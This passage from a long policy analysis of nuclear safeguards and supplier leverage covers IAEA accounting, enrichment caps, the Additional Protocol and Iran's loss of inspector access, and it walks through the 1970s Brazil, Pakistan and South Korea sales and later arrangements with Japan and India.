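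Near-real-time accounting addresses the large yearly error by having the operator calculate a balance every few days or weeks while the plant is running. In the example above, a monthly balance would cover about 670 kg of plutonium, so a 1% error would be 6.7 kg, less than one significant quantity. That figure is optimistic because the operator also has to estimate how much plutonium remains in the tanks and pipes. Even so, a sudden loss of a few tens of kilograms would stand out much sooner.

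Slow diversion is harder to catch. If each month's errors were random, they would partly cancel out, and the uncertainty over a year would be about 23 kg. But if one instrument always read 1% too high, the error would repeat every month and add up to the same 80 kg as before. The IAEA therefore tests the operator's instruments and looks for a steady drift in the results. It relies on cameras and seals where the measurements are too uncertain to rule out diversion.

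### Why caps at 5% and 20% matter

Limits on enrichment are easier to check than a plutonium balance, because they concern what a plant makes as well as how much. Inspectors can wipe surfaces inside a plant with a cloth and have the dust analysed. Even tiny particles enriched beyond the limit need explaining, though they don't prove that the operator exceeded it on purpose.

A 5% enrichment cap allows fuel for almost any existing power reactor, so a country whose programme consists only of ordinary power reactors gives up nothing it needs. The Bushehr reactor uses fuel enriched to 4.5%, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran set a lower limit of 3.67%. Some research reactors and newer designs need more than 5%, and governments that want them tend to ask for a limit of 20%.

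The IAEA uses 20% as its dividing line between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium. It treats uranium at or above this line as usable in a bomb without further enrichment. Its planning figures change abruptly there. A significant quantity is about 1,500 kg of uranium at 5% enrichment and about 375 kg just below 20%, but only 125 kg at 20%. The conversion time also falls from months to weeks at the line.

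Uranium enriched to 19.9% is physically almost the same as uranium enriched to 20.1%, although the legal line falls at 20%. A plant that has reached 20% has already done most of the enrichment work needed to reach 90%. A 20% cap therefore keeps a recipient within the legal limit but gives other governments much less time to react than a 5% cap would.

A cap on enrichment also needs a limit on the stockpile. In June 2025 Iran had about 6,000 kg of uranium enriched to between 2% and 5%. Without further enrichment it was useful only as reactor fuel, but by the IAEA's figures it amounted to up to four significant quantities, each roughly enough for a bomb if enriched further.

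### Plants that nobody declared

All these methods start from a government's declaration. A government that takes plutonium from a declared plant has to falsify records, get past seals and cameras, or hide the loss inside the measurement error. It has none of these problems if it builds a secret plant and feeds it with undeclared uranium, because inspectors have no opening stock to compare with later stocks. It could also combine the two, for example by taking used fuel from a declared reactor and reprocessing it in secret.

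Iraq showed how serious this gap was. It belonged to the NPT, and inspectors regularly checked its declared material and found it in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on enrichment at undeclared sites, including buildings near those the inspectors visited. The outside world learned the extent of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. Soon afterwards, IAEA samples from North Korea suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted.

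On paper, the IAEA already had the duty to make sure that all of Iraq's nuclear material was under safeguards, declared or not. In practice, it had concentrated on declared facilities and had few means of looking elsewhere. In 1993 it began a reform called Programme 93+2. It introduced some changes under its existing powers, such as wider use of environmental samples, and put the others into a model agreement that its Board approved in 1997. This is the Additional Protocol. The Arms Control Association lists its main additions:

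- access to places that support a nuclear programme but hold no nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops, research centres and uranium mines;
- inspections of any building on a nuclear site at short notice, normally 24 hours, or two hours if inspectors are already there;
- more information from the state, including its research and relevant imports;
- wider use of environmental sampling to look for traces of undeclared work;
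- access to undeclared locations when the IAEA needs to resolve a question.

Inspectors still usually need a reason to visit a particular place, and the state can hide commercial or military secrets during the visit. The 2026 agreement between the United States and Saudi Arabia replaces the protocol with a narrower arrangement.

If a state has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, the IAEA can eventually draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use. It first did so in 1999. Without the protocol, its yearly conclusion normally covers only declared material. The broader conclusion is based on inspectors looking widely and finding no sign of a problem, so it doesn't prove that there was none.

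Crisis Group reported in 2020 that inspectors using the protocol in Iran had visited one of two suspected locations and taken environmental samples, and were due to visit the other later that month. In May 2025 the IAEA completed a long investigation of four locations where Iran had carried out work or kept material without declaring it. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*, the agency found clear violations of Iran's agreement but no evidence of a current secret programme. Most of the work the inspectors uncovered was about two decades old.

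### How inspectors lost access in Iran

Iran never brought its Additional Protocol into force, but it applied the protocol voluntarily from 2003 to 2006 and again under the 2015 deal. In February 2021, nearly three years after the United States left the deal, Iran stopped applying the protocol, stopped giving early notice of new plants, and closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors. The IAEA could still visit the declared enrichment plants, but it no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran was making or where they went. Even if Iran reopened every declared plant to inspectors, they could not be sure that it had no centrifuges elsewhere.

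Inspectors lost most of their remaining access with the war of June 2025. On 12 June, the Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. In September, the IAEA and Iran agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections. By 19 November, inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities, Grossi told the Board (IAEA, 2025). The next day, the Board passed a resolution demanding more information, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over.

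The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to its Board dated 4 June, Iran had declared 22 facilities and one smaller location, but inspectors visited only the Bushehr power plant during the period covered. Satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its most highly enriched uranium, but the IAEA could not go in to check. It also did not know exactly where Iran's newest declared enrichment plant was.

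The position had hardly changed by November. In a report of 13 November, Grossi wrote that the IAEA could not conclude that Iran had diverted no declared material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Inspectors could not say where any of these stocks were:

| Enrichment | Iran's stock on 13 June 2025 (uranium in gas form when processed) |
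|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 kg |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 kg |

The last row matters most because the material in it contains up to 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA cannot rule out diversion, but it has not found any, and the uranium may still be in the tunnels. However, the agency has lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record that lets inspectors confirm that the material they see today is the material they measured before. If inspectors return, they will have to redo the inventory almost from the beginning, and a shortfall could be the result of bombing, poor records or diversion.

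Iran blames the attacks for inspectors' lack of access. Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, argued in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that nobody can give safe access to sites under bombardment, and that treaty law lets a state suspend duties that unforeseen events have made impossible. He also pointed out that the agency had withdrawn its own inspectors and had never reported the diversion of "one gram" of material. The IAEA answers that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement on its own, and that its inspectors have been ready to return for months.

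Iran's argument is reasonable for a ruined enrichment hall with unexploded bombs nearby. It is weaker for the 13 declared facilities that escaped damage in 2025, since inspectors returned to many of them that autumn. It also doesn't explain why Iran has not sent the written report on its uranium that the agreement requires. But a government that has twice come under attack soon after critical IAEA findings has an obvious reason not to reveal where its uranium is. Bombing a safeguarded plant makes it harder to inspect and may make other governments less willing to accept inspections.

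Bushehr is the only site inspectors can still visit. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, says this is because Russia insists on it. Grossi told the Security Council in October that Iran was also helping to arrange equipment to check Bushehr's used fuel before it goes into a new storage facility. Bushehr is also the site where Iran depends on a foreign supplier, which fits the argument that dependence gives a supplier some influence over the recipient, though here only at the plant it supplies.

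### Would a warning come in time?

Critics have long argued that safeguards may reveal a violation too late to prevent a bomb. The IAEA's own figures lend them some support. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, a paper on the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's website, quotes the agency's principle that detection time should roughly match conversion time. Yet the agency's detection goal for separated plutonium is a month, although plutonium metal could be made into bomb parts in 7–10 days. Inspectors then need time to investigate, and governments need time to agree on a response. In Iran's case, the IAEA's Board took 15 months after its June 2025 finding to report the country to the Security Council, according to The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

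The IAEA replies that it has never promised certainty and aims to give "credible assurances" and deter cheating through the risk of early detection. A government planning to cheat has to consider the chance of exposure at every step, including preparations not counted in the conversion times. It can't know which containers inspectors will test or what their samples will reveal. The agency has also said that detecting a diversion early lets it alert the world, but that its funding has not kept up with its work.

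This is a good answer for power reactors and low-enriched uranium, where a cheating government would need months to make a weapon. It is much less convincing for a stock of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The IAEA accepts that nobody can quantify deterrence, and more frequent inspections help little when the material can be converted for weapons use in a week. A supplier can do more by preventing such stocks from building up, through take-back clauses, enrichment caps and consent rights over reprocessing.

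Even a prompt warning helps only if somebody acts on it. In December 2002 North Korea broke the IAEA's seals on about 8,000 used fuel rods, and the agency confirmed this almost at once, as VOA (2002) reported. The seals had worked as intended, but North Korea then expelled the inspectors and announced that it was leaving the NPT. Other governments had nearly four years to respond before North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006.

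## When another government objects: Brazil, Pakistan and South Korea in the 1970s

Between 1974 and 1978, the United States tried to stop or change three sales of sensitive nuclear plants by its allies. West Germany had agreed to sell Brazil both enrichment and reprocessing technology, and France had agreed to sell reprocessing plants to Pakistan and South Korea. All three recipients promised peaceful use and accepted IAEA inspection of what they bought, so the sales broke no treaty. After India's nuclear test in May 1974, many American officials no longer thought such promises were enough. South Korea gave up its plant, France withdrew from the Pakistani project after handing over most of the designs, and West Germany refused to cancel its sale to Brazil.

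### What Brazil bought

Brazil's military government wanted to master the whole fuel cycle. In 1971 it ordered its first power reactor, Angra 1, from the American company Westinghouse, but the United States left enrichment and reprocessing out of the sale. In August 1974, the US Atomic Energy Commission announced that it could not promise fuel for Brazil's later reactors because world demand had outgrown its capacity. As Patti and Spektor (2020) point out in *We Are Not a Nonproliferation Agency*, a history drawn from American and Brazilian archives, contracts signed two months earlier allowed for this. Brazil still saw the announcement as proof that the United States was unreliable, and complained that Washington had not suspended similar contracts with Israel and Egypt.

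By then Brazil had been talking to West Germany for six months. The agreement they signed in Bonn on 27 June 1975 provided for up to eight reactors, help with uranium mining, and plants for enrichment and reprocessing. It was worth about 12 billion marks, according to Bandarra's *From Bonn with love* (2021), and Chancellor Helmut Schmidt's government expected it to create more than 100,000 jobs over 15 years. The reactor builder KWU, a joint venture of Siemens and AEG, needed foreign orders to compete with the American firms that dominated the market. West Germany would also gain access to Brazilian uranium.

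Brazil had wanted Urenco's centrifuges but got the jet nozzle, an experimental enrichment method. Operators blow uranium gas, diluted with a lighter gas, around a tight curve so that the heavier uranium-238 moves to the outside. The method uses a great deal of electricity, and nobody had yet shown that it could work commercially.

Historians disagree about who kept the centrifuges out of the deal. Bandarra credits a British and Dutch veto, while a collection of Brazilian documents from the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, credits American pressure, as do Patti and Spektor. But Patti and Spektor date Bonn's decision to May 1974, about three months before Washington learned of the talks. If that date is right, the Americans reinforced a decision Bonn had already made. West German officials did not tell Brazil at once, perhaps for fear of losing the reactor orders. They believed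 the jet nozzle was too inefficient to produce bomb material, but South Africa later adapted the technology to do so.

### Five American requests

In March 1975 the United States asked West Germany to delay its nuclear deal with Brazil until the main suppliers could agree on common rules. The West German ambassador, Berndt von Staden, delivered the reply on 21 March. According to the State Department's *Telegram 66020 From the Department of State to the Embassy*, West Germany thought that it had got the best terms it could from Brazil and that other suppliers were unlikely to agree on stricter ones. It did not want to delay any longer, given the "legitimate interests of our nuclear industry".

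Fred Iklé, head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the ambassador that the United States had more than fifty reactors and no working reprocessing plant, so he wondered why Brazil wanted one. He also worried that Washington's refusal to let Iran store plutonium made from American fuel would be awkward to defend if Brazil, which rejected the NPT, faced fewer controls than Iran, which belonged to it. In "Briefing Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency," Iklé and his colleague George Vest warned that the sale could prevent the suppliers from agreeing on any common limits.

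American officials then gave the West German embassy five requests in case Bonn went ahead. The State Department's *Telegram 69772 From the Department of State to the Embassy* lists them and acknowledges that Bonn had already asked Brazil, without success, for IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear activities and a general promise not to acquire nuclear explosives.

The table compares these requests with the 1975 agreement and with the safeguards agreement (IAEA document INFCIRC/237) that Brazil, West Germany and the IAEA signed on 26 February 1976. Both texts appear in the United Nations' *Treaty Series* (1984).

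| American request | What the two agreements provided |
|---|---|
| A continuing West German role in the enrichment and reprocessing programmes, with joint ownership and staff on site | No guarantee, though the two countries planned joint companies |
| Clear rules on when a new plant counts as using West German technology | A presumption lasting twenty years |
| Special safeguards for both kinds of plant, and low enrichment only | Any special procedures the IAEA later adopted for enrichment plants, but no cap on enrichment |
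| West German safeguards if the IAEA's ended | Nothing |
| West German control over the timetable for building the plants | Nothing |

INFCIRC/237 was still stricter than many earlier agreements. Brazil promised not to use West German supplies, or anything made with them, for nuclear weapons, other military purposes or "any other nuclear explosive device". The last phrase closed the loophole India had used. The safeguards also covered information. When West Germany first transferred enrichment or reprocessing technology, it had to send the IAEA a description. If Brazil built a plant in the next twenty years using "the same or essentially the same" physical or chemical process, the plant would count as a copy and come under safeguards, without inspectors having to prove where the drawings came from.

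The presumption did not extend to other enrichment processes. West Germany had transferred the jet nozzle, so Brazil could build centrifuges without triggering the presumption. Brazil's refusal to accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities mattered so much because those safeguards would have covered centrifuges too.

At a meeting in Bonn that spring, the West Germans said that Brazil would not buy the reactors without the sensitive plants. The American delegation had warned that suppliers would come under pressure to offer such plants as a "sweetener" for reactor sales, according to the State Department's *Telegram 5604 From the Embassy in the Federal Republic of Germany*. The West Germans' account of the negotiations suggests that this was already happening.

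### Kissinger, Carter and a missed bargain

Kissinger, still Secretary of State, did not press the matter hard. He regarded Brazil as an important Cold War ally and feared that France would take the order if West Germany dropped it. He kept the subject off the agenda in his talks with Schmidt. In June 1975, angry about leaks to the newspapers, he told his staff, "We are not a nonproliferation agency." In February 1976 he flew to Brazil and promised to support the safeguards agreement, which the IAEA's Board approved on 24 February.

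Jimmy Carter attacked the sale during his presidential campaign that year. He called for a moratorium on sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants, including those already under contract. After Carter won the election, President Gerald Ford's officials tried to settle the matter privately before leaving office. In November 1976 they offered Brazil economic help and a guaranteed supply of fuel if it gave up the sensitive plants. The Brazilians answered that they could not cancel outright for political reasons, but that "some arrangement for a moratorium" might be acceptable.

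According to the historians Patti and Spektor, Seymour Rubin, an American lawyer close to Carter, then travelled to Brasília as a private emissary for both Ford and Carter, and found the Brazilian president's chief of staff receptive. Charles Robinson, Ford's deputy secretary of state, recalled that President Ernesto Geisel himself agreed to further secret talks in January 1977. Patti and Spektor found no document confirming Robinson's visit, but secrecy would have made sense for Geisel, who was trying to relax military rule and needed to avoid looking weak to army hardliners.

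The talks collapsed within weeks. Joseph Nye, an incoming Carter official, told American journalists off the record about the effort to stop the transfers. Vice President Walter Mondale went to Bonn without involving Brazil and said the United States was "unalterably opposed" to the transfers. The State Department then issued a press release claiming that Brazil had agreed to renegotiate. Brazil had ended the talks by mid-February. The two governments had signed nothing, so a moratorium might have fallen through anyway, but American officials had made it much harder for Geisel to accept one.

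Carter had no more success with Schmidt. Schmidt's ministers insisted that West Germany must honour the contract, and the government let KWU and other firms deliver detailed blueprints, though the ministers suggested that a European consortium could run the reprocessing plant in Brazil. In June 1977 the West German government announced that it would stop selling reprocessing plants until further notice, but it exempted the Brazilian deal.

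### The Dutch price for fuel

The Dutch government had more specific leverage. Brazil's new reactors would need fuel from Urenco until the country's own enrichment plant was ready, and Urenco could export that fuel only if Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany all agreed. Britain was fairly easy to satisfy. The Dutch at first demanded that Brazil join the NPT, arguing that it could otherwise use reprocessed plutonium to make a crude bomb.

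In 1978 the three governments agreed on terms for the plutonium. Brazil would store it on its own soil under West German supervision and IAEA safeguards, and British and Dutch officials could visit on request. Brazil could export reprocessed material only with West German consent. Bandarra adds that the Dutch also had a commercial motive, fearing American retaliation against the enrichment plant they were building at Almelo.

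The Dutch still got a control over plutonium that Washington had failed to get in 1975. Brazil needed something from the Dutch and could accept their condition without cancelling the deal.

### One reactor and a secret programme

Only one of the eight planned reactors, Angra 2, has been completed, and it did not start operating until 2000. Technical problems, rising costs and the West German government's fading enthusiasm had nearly halted the cooperation by the end of the 1970s. The jet nozzle enrichment method never proved commercially viable. American pressure helped to delay the programme, but money would probably have run short anyway.

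When Geisel met his nuclear advisers in February 1978, they complained about the jet nozzle and discussed asking West Germany for centrifuges again. According to the Wilson Center's summary, Geisel and his foreign minister were prepared to consider joining the NPT to get them. Brazil's objections to the treaty were therefore less absolute than its diplomats claimed.

Instead, Brazil began a secret "parallel programme" that year, without safeguards, to enrich uranium, build a nuclear-powered submarine and develop nuclear explosives. Brazil bought materials and expertise abroad and cooperated with Argentina, China and Iraq. It kept the programme separate from the West German projects and gave it separate institutions and a separate budget. In 1987 the government announced that Brazilian scientists had learned to enrich uranium with centrifuges.

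Outside pressure may have brought the secret programme forward and strengthened its supporters. The Wilson Center partly blames that pressure for the programme, and Patti and Spektor show that Brazilian officials responded to Carter's campaign by considering whether to speed up their own enrichment and reprocessing projects. But some Brazilian officers would probably have wanted the programme anyway. The military government had decided by 1967 to keep open the option of a nuclear explosive, and the West German plants could not serve that purpose while inspectors watched them.

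Brazil never built a bomb. Its civilian governments abandoned the work on explosives, accepted joint inspections with Argentina and, in 1998, joined the NPT. A protocol suspended the old safeguards that October, according to the IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement of 26 February 1976*.

### France and Pakistan

France's sale to Pakistan was smaller but more worrying. Pakistan had only one small power reactor, supplied by Canada, so it had little commercial use for the large reprocessing plant that a French company contracted to design in 1974. Pakistan had also refused to join the NPT, and its prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, had started a weapons programme after the country lost a war with India in 1971.

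On paper the conditions were strong. France and Pakistan signed their agreement on 17 March 1976 and a safeguards agreement with the IAEA the next day. Pakistan gave the same pledge as Brazil against weapons, other nuclear explosives and any other military use. The safeguards also covered copies of the plant. For a period that the two governments were to agree, any reprocessing plant in Pakistan that used solvent extraction would count as based on French technology. Solvent extraction is the standard method, so this rule would have covered almost any reprocessing plant Pakistan was likely to build, but it did not apply to enrichment.

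The United States first offered Pakistan an incentive to give up the deal. Patti and Spektor report that by December 1976 Bhutto had agreed to postpone the plant indefinitely in return for American approval to buy A-7 attack aircraft. But Carter's administration withdrew the aircraft offer in 1977, and that July the army overthrew Bhutto. His replacement, General Zia-ul-Haq, still wanted the plant.

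French policy was changing too. Prime Minister Jacques Chirac, who had supported the sale, resigned in August 1976. A week later President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing set up and chaired a council to oversee nuclear exports, which reduced the influence of the atomic energy officials who favoured them. In December France announced that it would sell no more reprocessing plants, though it still intended to honour the Pakistani contract. French officials later proposed redesigning the plant to produce plutonium mixed with uranium, which Pakistan could not have used directly in a bomb. Pakistan refused, and France withdrew from the deal in 1978.

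The American campaign slowed Pakistan's plutonium route, but France withdrew only after the French company had delivered most of the plans, and Pakistan continued reprocessing work on a smaller scale near Islamabad. By 1976, two years before France withdrew, Pakistan had also begun building centrifuges from the designs Khan had stolen, so the loss of the French plant did not cause its turn to enrichment.

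After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States needed Pakistan's help and resumed the aid it had cut off in 1979. Pakistan could reasonably conclude that it could keep enriching uranium and still receive American aid.

### France and South Korea

South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, wanted a bomb largely because he doubted that the United States would defend his country. In 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in South Korea. Park started a secret weapons programme soon afterwards, and the fall of South Vietnam in 1975 gave him further reason to worry.

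Burr's *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976* uses declassified papers to show how Washington found out about the program. In July 1974 the American embassy in Seoul reported only a "visceral feeling" that senior defence planners wanted the ability to make nuclear weapons. By November officials knew that South Korea was negotiating for a French reprocessing plant. A report for Kissinger that month estimated that the country could have a bomb by 1980 if it violated safeguards.

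Canada acted first. It made the sale of a power reactor to South Korea conditional on the country joining the NPT, which it did in April 1975. Any plutonium from the French plant would then come under safeguards. The United States still wanted the plant cancelled. South Korea could have run it legally for years, built up a stock of plutonium and then left the treaty.

The American ambassador, Richard Sneider, advised his government to be direct and firm and to avoid "pussy-footing". South Korea resisted at first. In September 1975 its acting foreign minister, Lho Shing-yong, refused to cancel a plant that he said was only for study and research. He pointed out that Japan, which was not yet bound by the NPT, was doing the same. A month later the South Korean ambassador in Washington argued that the plant was too small to make weapons material. Deputy Secretary of State Robert Ingersoll replied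 that in a year of continuous operation it could separate 20 kg of plutonium, enough for about three bombs of the Nagasaki type. The ambassador called this "devastating" and admitted that his government might have to give way if Washington insisted.

The United States pressed South Korea to give up the reprocessing plant it was buying from France. American officials warned that the plant would endanger loans for South Korea's next American reactor, access to American nuclear technology and, in the end, the wider political and military partnership. They also offered help with nuclear research that did not involve reprocessing. France, which had agreed to the sale before India's test and had since grown uneasy about it, did not try to save the contract. South Korea dropped the plan in January 1976.

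This was the clearest American success of the three cases, though it did not end South Korean interest in the technology. In 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had separated a tiny amount of plutonium in the early 1980s without declaring it.

### What made pressure work

| | West Germany–Brazil | France–Pakistan | France–South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold | Up to eight reactors, jet-nozzle enrichment, reprocessing | A large reprocessing plant | A small reprocessing plant |
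| Recipient in the NPT? | No | No | Yes, from April 1975 |
| Main objectors | United States, Netherlands, Soviet Union | United States | United States, Canada |
| Main leverage | Fuel supplies | Aircraft and aid | Loans, reactors and the alliance |
| Result | Tighter controls, no cancellation | French withdrawal in 1978 | Cancellation in January 1976 |
| Recipient's next step | A secret enrichment programme | Centrifuges, already under way | Research cooperation with the United States |

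Dependence explains much of the difference. South Korea relied on the United States for its defence, and on American and Canadian suppliers for reactors and finance. Brazil wanted American fuel but had no comparable fear of invasion. Pakistan valued American weapons, but its leaders feared India more than losing American aid.

An alliance gives the objecting government leverage, but using that leverage can be risky. Park had sought a bomb because he feared that American troops might leave, so a threat to end the partnership could have given him more reason to want one. The threat worked because he could still keep the alliance by giving up the plant, which would not have been true if Washington had already decided to abandon South Korea.

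Alliance ties also protected the suppliers. Senator Abraham Ribicoff proposed in 1976 that the United States withhold reactor fuel from France and West Germany unless they tightened their export rules. That might have worked, but it would have caused a serious quarrel with two of America's most important European allies. In South Korea's case, Washington avoided such a quarrel by putting most of the pressure on the recipient.

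Timing also mattered. South Korea gave up its plant before construction had begun, when cancelling cost relatively little. France withdrew from the Pakistani project after it had handed over most of the plans. The Americans were already late in West Germany's case in March 1975, because the cabinet was expected to decide within weeks and KWU was counting on the orders.

Divisions inside each supplier's government help explain why France moved further than West Germany. Giscard could take control of nuclear exports from the officials who promoted them. In West Germany, the foreign ministry favoured tighter limits, while the economics and research ministries favoured the sale. Schmidt wanted the jobs from the sale, and the industry that would provide them was an important supporter of his coalition. An outside government can strengthen officials who already want tighter limits, but it can't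 easily persuade a government in which no one does.

Divisions in Washington hurt the American effort. Kissinger apologised to the Brazilians for his own government's objections, and the offers Ford's officials made to Brazil and Pakistan barely outlasted his presidency. A recipient has little reason to give up a signed contract for a promise that the next administration may drop.

### Do sanctions work?

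Congress tried to make American threats more predictable. The Symington amendment of 1976 restricted economic and military aid to countries that supplied or received enrichment or reprocessing technology without accepting broad safeguards. A 1977 law strengthened the rules on reprocessing.

In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Miller used data from 1950 to 2000 and found that American sanctions since the late 1970s had usually failed to stop weapons programmes already under way. He argues that they did discourage countries that depended on the United States from starting one. Because the countries that went ahead were mostly those with little to lose from sanctions, counting only the sanctions actually imposed makes the policy look less effective than it is.

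South Korea fits this explanation well. Park began his programme before he had much reason to expect a serious American threat, and backed down when one came. Pakistan fits too, because it had begun its programme before the new laws and was willing to accept the penalties. Still, it is hard to prove that threats deterred countries that never started a programme. Many of America's partners joined the NPT in the same period, and some may never have wanted a bomb. Miller's statistical controls reduce that problem but don't remove it.

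Some American officials and industry supporters argue that the United States has lost the leverage it had in the 1970s. This is largely true of commercial leverage, because customers can now buy fuel and reactors elsewhere. The decline began partly through Washington's own choice, since its 1974 fuel announcement helped push Brazil towards West Germany.

The argument is weaker for countries that rely on American protection. South Korea stood to lose American troops as well as a reactor loan, and no rival reactor vendor could have replaced the troops. A government today might have similar leverage over a close ally but very little over a country that can get both its reactors and its security elsewhere.

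### The recipients' complaint

All three recipients had reason to feel that other governments were changing the rules after the fact. Brazil and Pakistan had accepted safeguards that the IAEA's Board approved, but other governments then demanded that they give up the plants altogether. Carter said of such sales that "the contracts have been signed, but the deliveries need not to be made". Brazilian officials saw the new suppliers' group as a cartel, and one member of Brazil's congress protested that Brazil and West Germany were "not two colonies of the US".

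The complaint is strongest against France, which had signed an agreement with Pakistan and then asked for a different plant. It is weaker against the United States, which was not a party to any of the three sales and had never promised to accept them. Governments are also entitled to respond to new evidence. Pakistan and South Korea both had weapons programmes, as the United States had suspected.

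But Lho's question about Japan had no good legal answer. South Korea had joined the NPT, yet the United States was asking it to give up a technology that Japan was allowed to use. Washington trusted Japan more and did not want to reopen a settled programme there. That may have been a sensible judgement about risk, but a South Korean official had little reason to see it as equal treatment.

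## Loosening the terms later: Japan, India and South Korea

In 1977, less than two years after Lho complained about Japan's programme, Jimmy Carter's new administration tried to keep Japan's reprocessing plant at Tokai from starting as planned. It backed down within months, and in 1988 a new agreement gave Japan advance consent to reprocess American-supplied fuel for decades. In 2008 the United States persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from the group's main condition of supply, although the group was formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. The United States has been discussing looser terms for South Korea since 2025.

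### Japan gets its plant started

In April 1977 President Carter indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States and hoped other countries would do the same. Japan had just finished building a reprocessing plant at Tokai, which was to process fuel of American origin. Under a 1968 agreement between the two countries, it could not do so until both governments agreed that safeguards would work there.

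Japan then got about 75% of its energy from Middle Eastern oil states, according to a declassified American paper published by the National Security Archive. The American ambassador, Mike Mansfield, later recalled that Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda had called the Tokai plant a matter of life and death. Mansfield told Washington that the plant was the most critical issue between the two countries, and Carter promised to involve himself personally (Smith, Holbrooke and Nye, *Options Paper to the President on the Japanese Nuclear Reprocessing Facility*, 1977). The Japan Times' *U.S. withdrew opposition to Tokai plant* (2003) credits Mansfield with changing Carter's mind.

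American negotiators first asked Japan to modify the plant to make its product harder to use in a bomb. Japan refused but agreed to study the idea, and a joint technical team found no modification that Washington was willing to insist on. In September 1977 the two governments agreed that Tokai could run unmodified for two years and process up to 99 tonnes of American-origin fuel. In return, Japan promised to postpone large-scale use of plutonium and delayed a plant for converting it into fuel. Carter also kept the support of the one close ally that had broadly backed his new policy on reprocessing.

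The two-year limit was meant to keep the question open, but the governments extended the arrangement several times. Each extension made it harder to imagine closing a plant that Japan had paid for and was running.

### Consent for thirty years

Japan next wanted to use plutonium in fast breeder reactors, which can make more plutonium than they consume. The Japan Times (2017) describes a split in Washington between officials who wanted smooth relations with Tokyo and others who feared growing stocks of plutonium. The second group had some good evidence. One American official noted that Japan's private forecasts of its nuclear capacity were only half its public ones, which suggested that even energy-poor Japan would not need much plutonium for a long time (National Security Archive). Another declassified paper proposed resolving the dispute by giving advance approval to countries with "good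 non-proliferation credentials" instead of judging each shipment separately (National Security Archive).

Japan got roughly that in an agreement signed in 1987, which took effect the next year. It could reprocess American-origin fuel and use the plutonium at listed facilities for thirty years without asking each time. The United States could suspend the consent only in exceptional cases, such as a serious new risk that weapons would spread. In exchange, Japan accepted the stricter conditions of the 1978 Act, which its old agreement predated. *What the New U.S.–South Korea Civil Nuclear Cooperation Agreement Means* (Kim and Hibbs, 2015) adds that Japan took on expanded controls and "onerous transparency conditions" after years of negotiation.

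Critics thought this was a bad deal for the United States. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Testimony* against the agreement, the United States controlled more than 80% of Japan's plutonium through its consent rights and was about to give that control away. The Reagan administration had argued that the agreement would make nuclear trade more stable and predictable. *Testimony* agreed that it would "for Japan," implying that the United States would not benefit in the same way.

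The breeders never reached commercial scale, but Japan still accumulated plutonium. It had already contracted with British and French plants to reprocess much of its used fuel, and its stock had grown to about 48 tonnes when Burr wrote *Japan Announces Policy Change on Plutonium Overhang*. The latest official figure, from the Cabinet Office's *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026), is 44.4 tonnes at the end of 2025, with about 9.9 tonnes in Japan, 21.7 in Britain and 12.8 in France. The IAEA's planning figure for a significant quantity is 8 kg, so the plutonium in Japan alone amounts to more than 1,200 significant quantities.

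Japan separated no plutonium in 2025 and used none. The amount on its own soil rose by 1.3 tonnes only because a shipment of finished fuel arrived from France. Japan has had a policy of reducing its plutonium stock since 2018, but progress is slow. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) expected reactors to use about 0.7 tonnes in the year to March 2027, and at that rate the existing stock would last more than sixty years. The Rokkasho plant is due to be completed in the same year but not to start operating until later. Once running, it could separate around eight tonnes a year.

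None of this breaks the agreement or the NPT. In June 2026 the IAEA again concluded that all of Japan's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. The weakness is that the United States asked for too little in 1987. It obtained inspection, reporting and physical protection, but it did not cap Japan's plutonium stock or tie reprocessing to what Japan's reactors could burn. Japan would have lost little by accepting a cap, because it already said it did not want plutonium without a purpose. The agreement's initial thirty-year term ended in 2018, and it now continues until either side gives six months' notice. Washington could still ask for a cap, but that would mean asking a close ally to idle a plant on which it has spent decades.

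### India's exemption

India was a harder case because it was still outside the NPT and refused to put all its nuclear facilities under safeguards, which the suppliers' guidelines required. It was short of uranium and could buy very little abroad.

In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced a bargain. The United States would change its own law and seek a change in the suppliers' rules. India promised to:

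- separate its civilian plants from its military ones and put the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards;
- accept an Additional Protocol for those plants;
- continue its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests;
- refrain from selling enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries without it;
- bring its export controls into line with the suppliers' guidelines;
- support talks on a treaty to end production of material for bombs.

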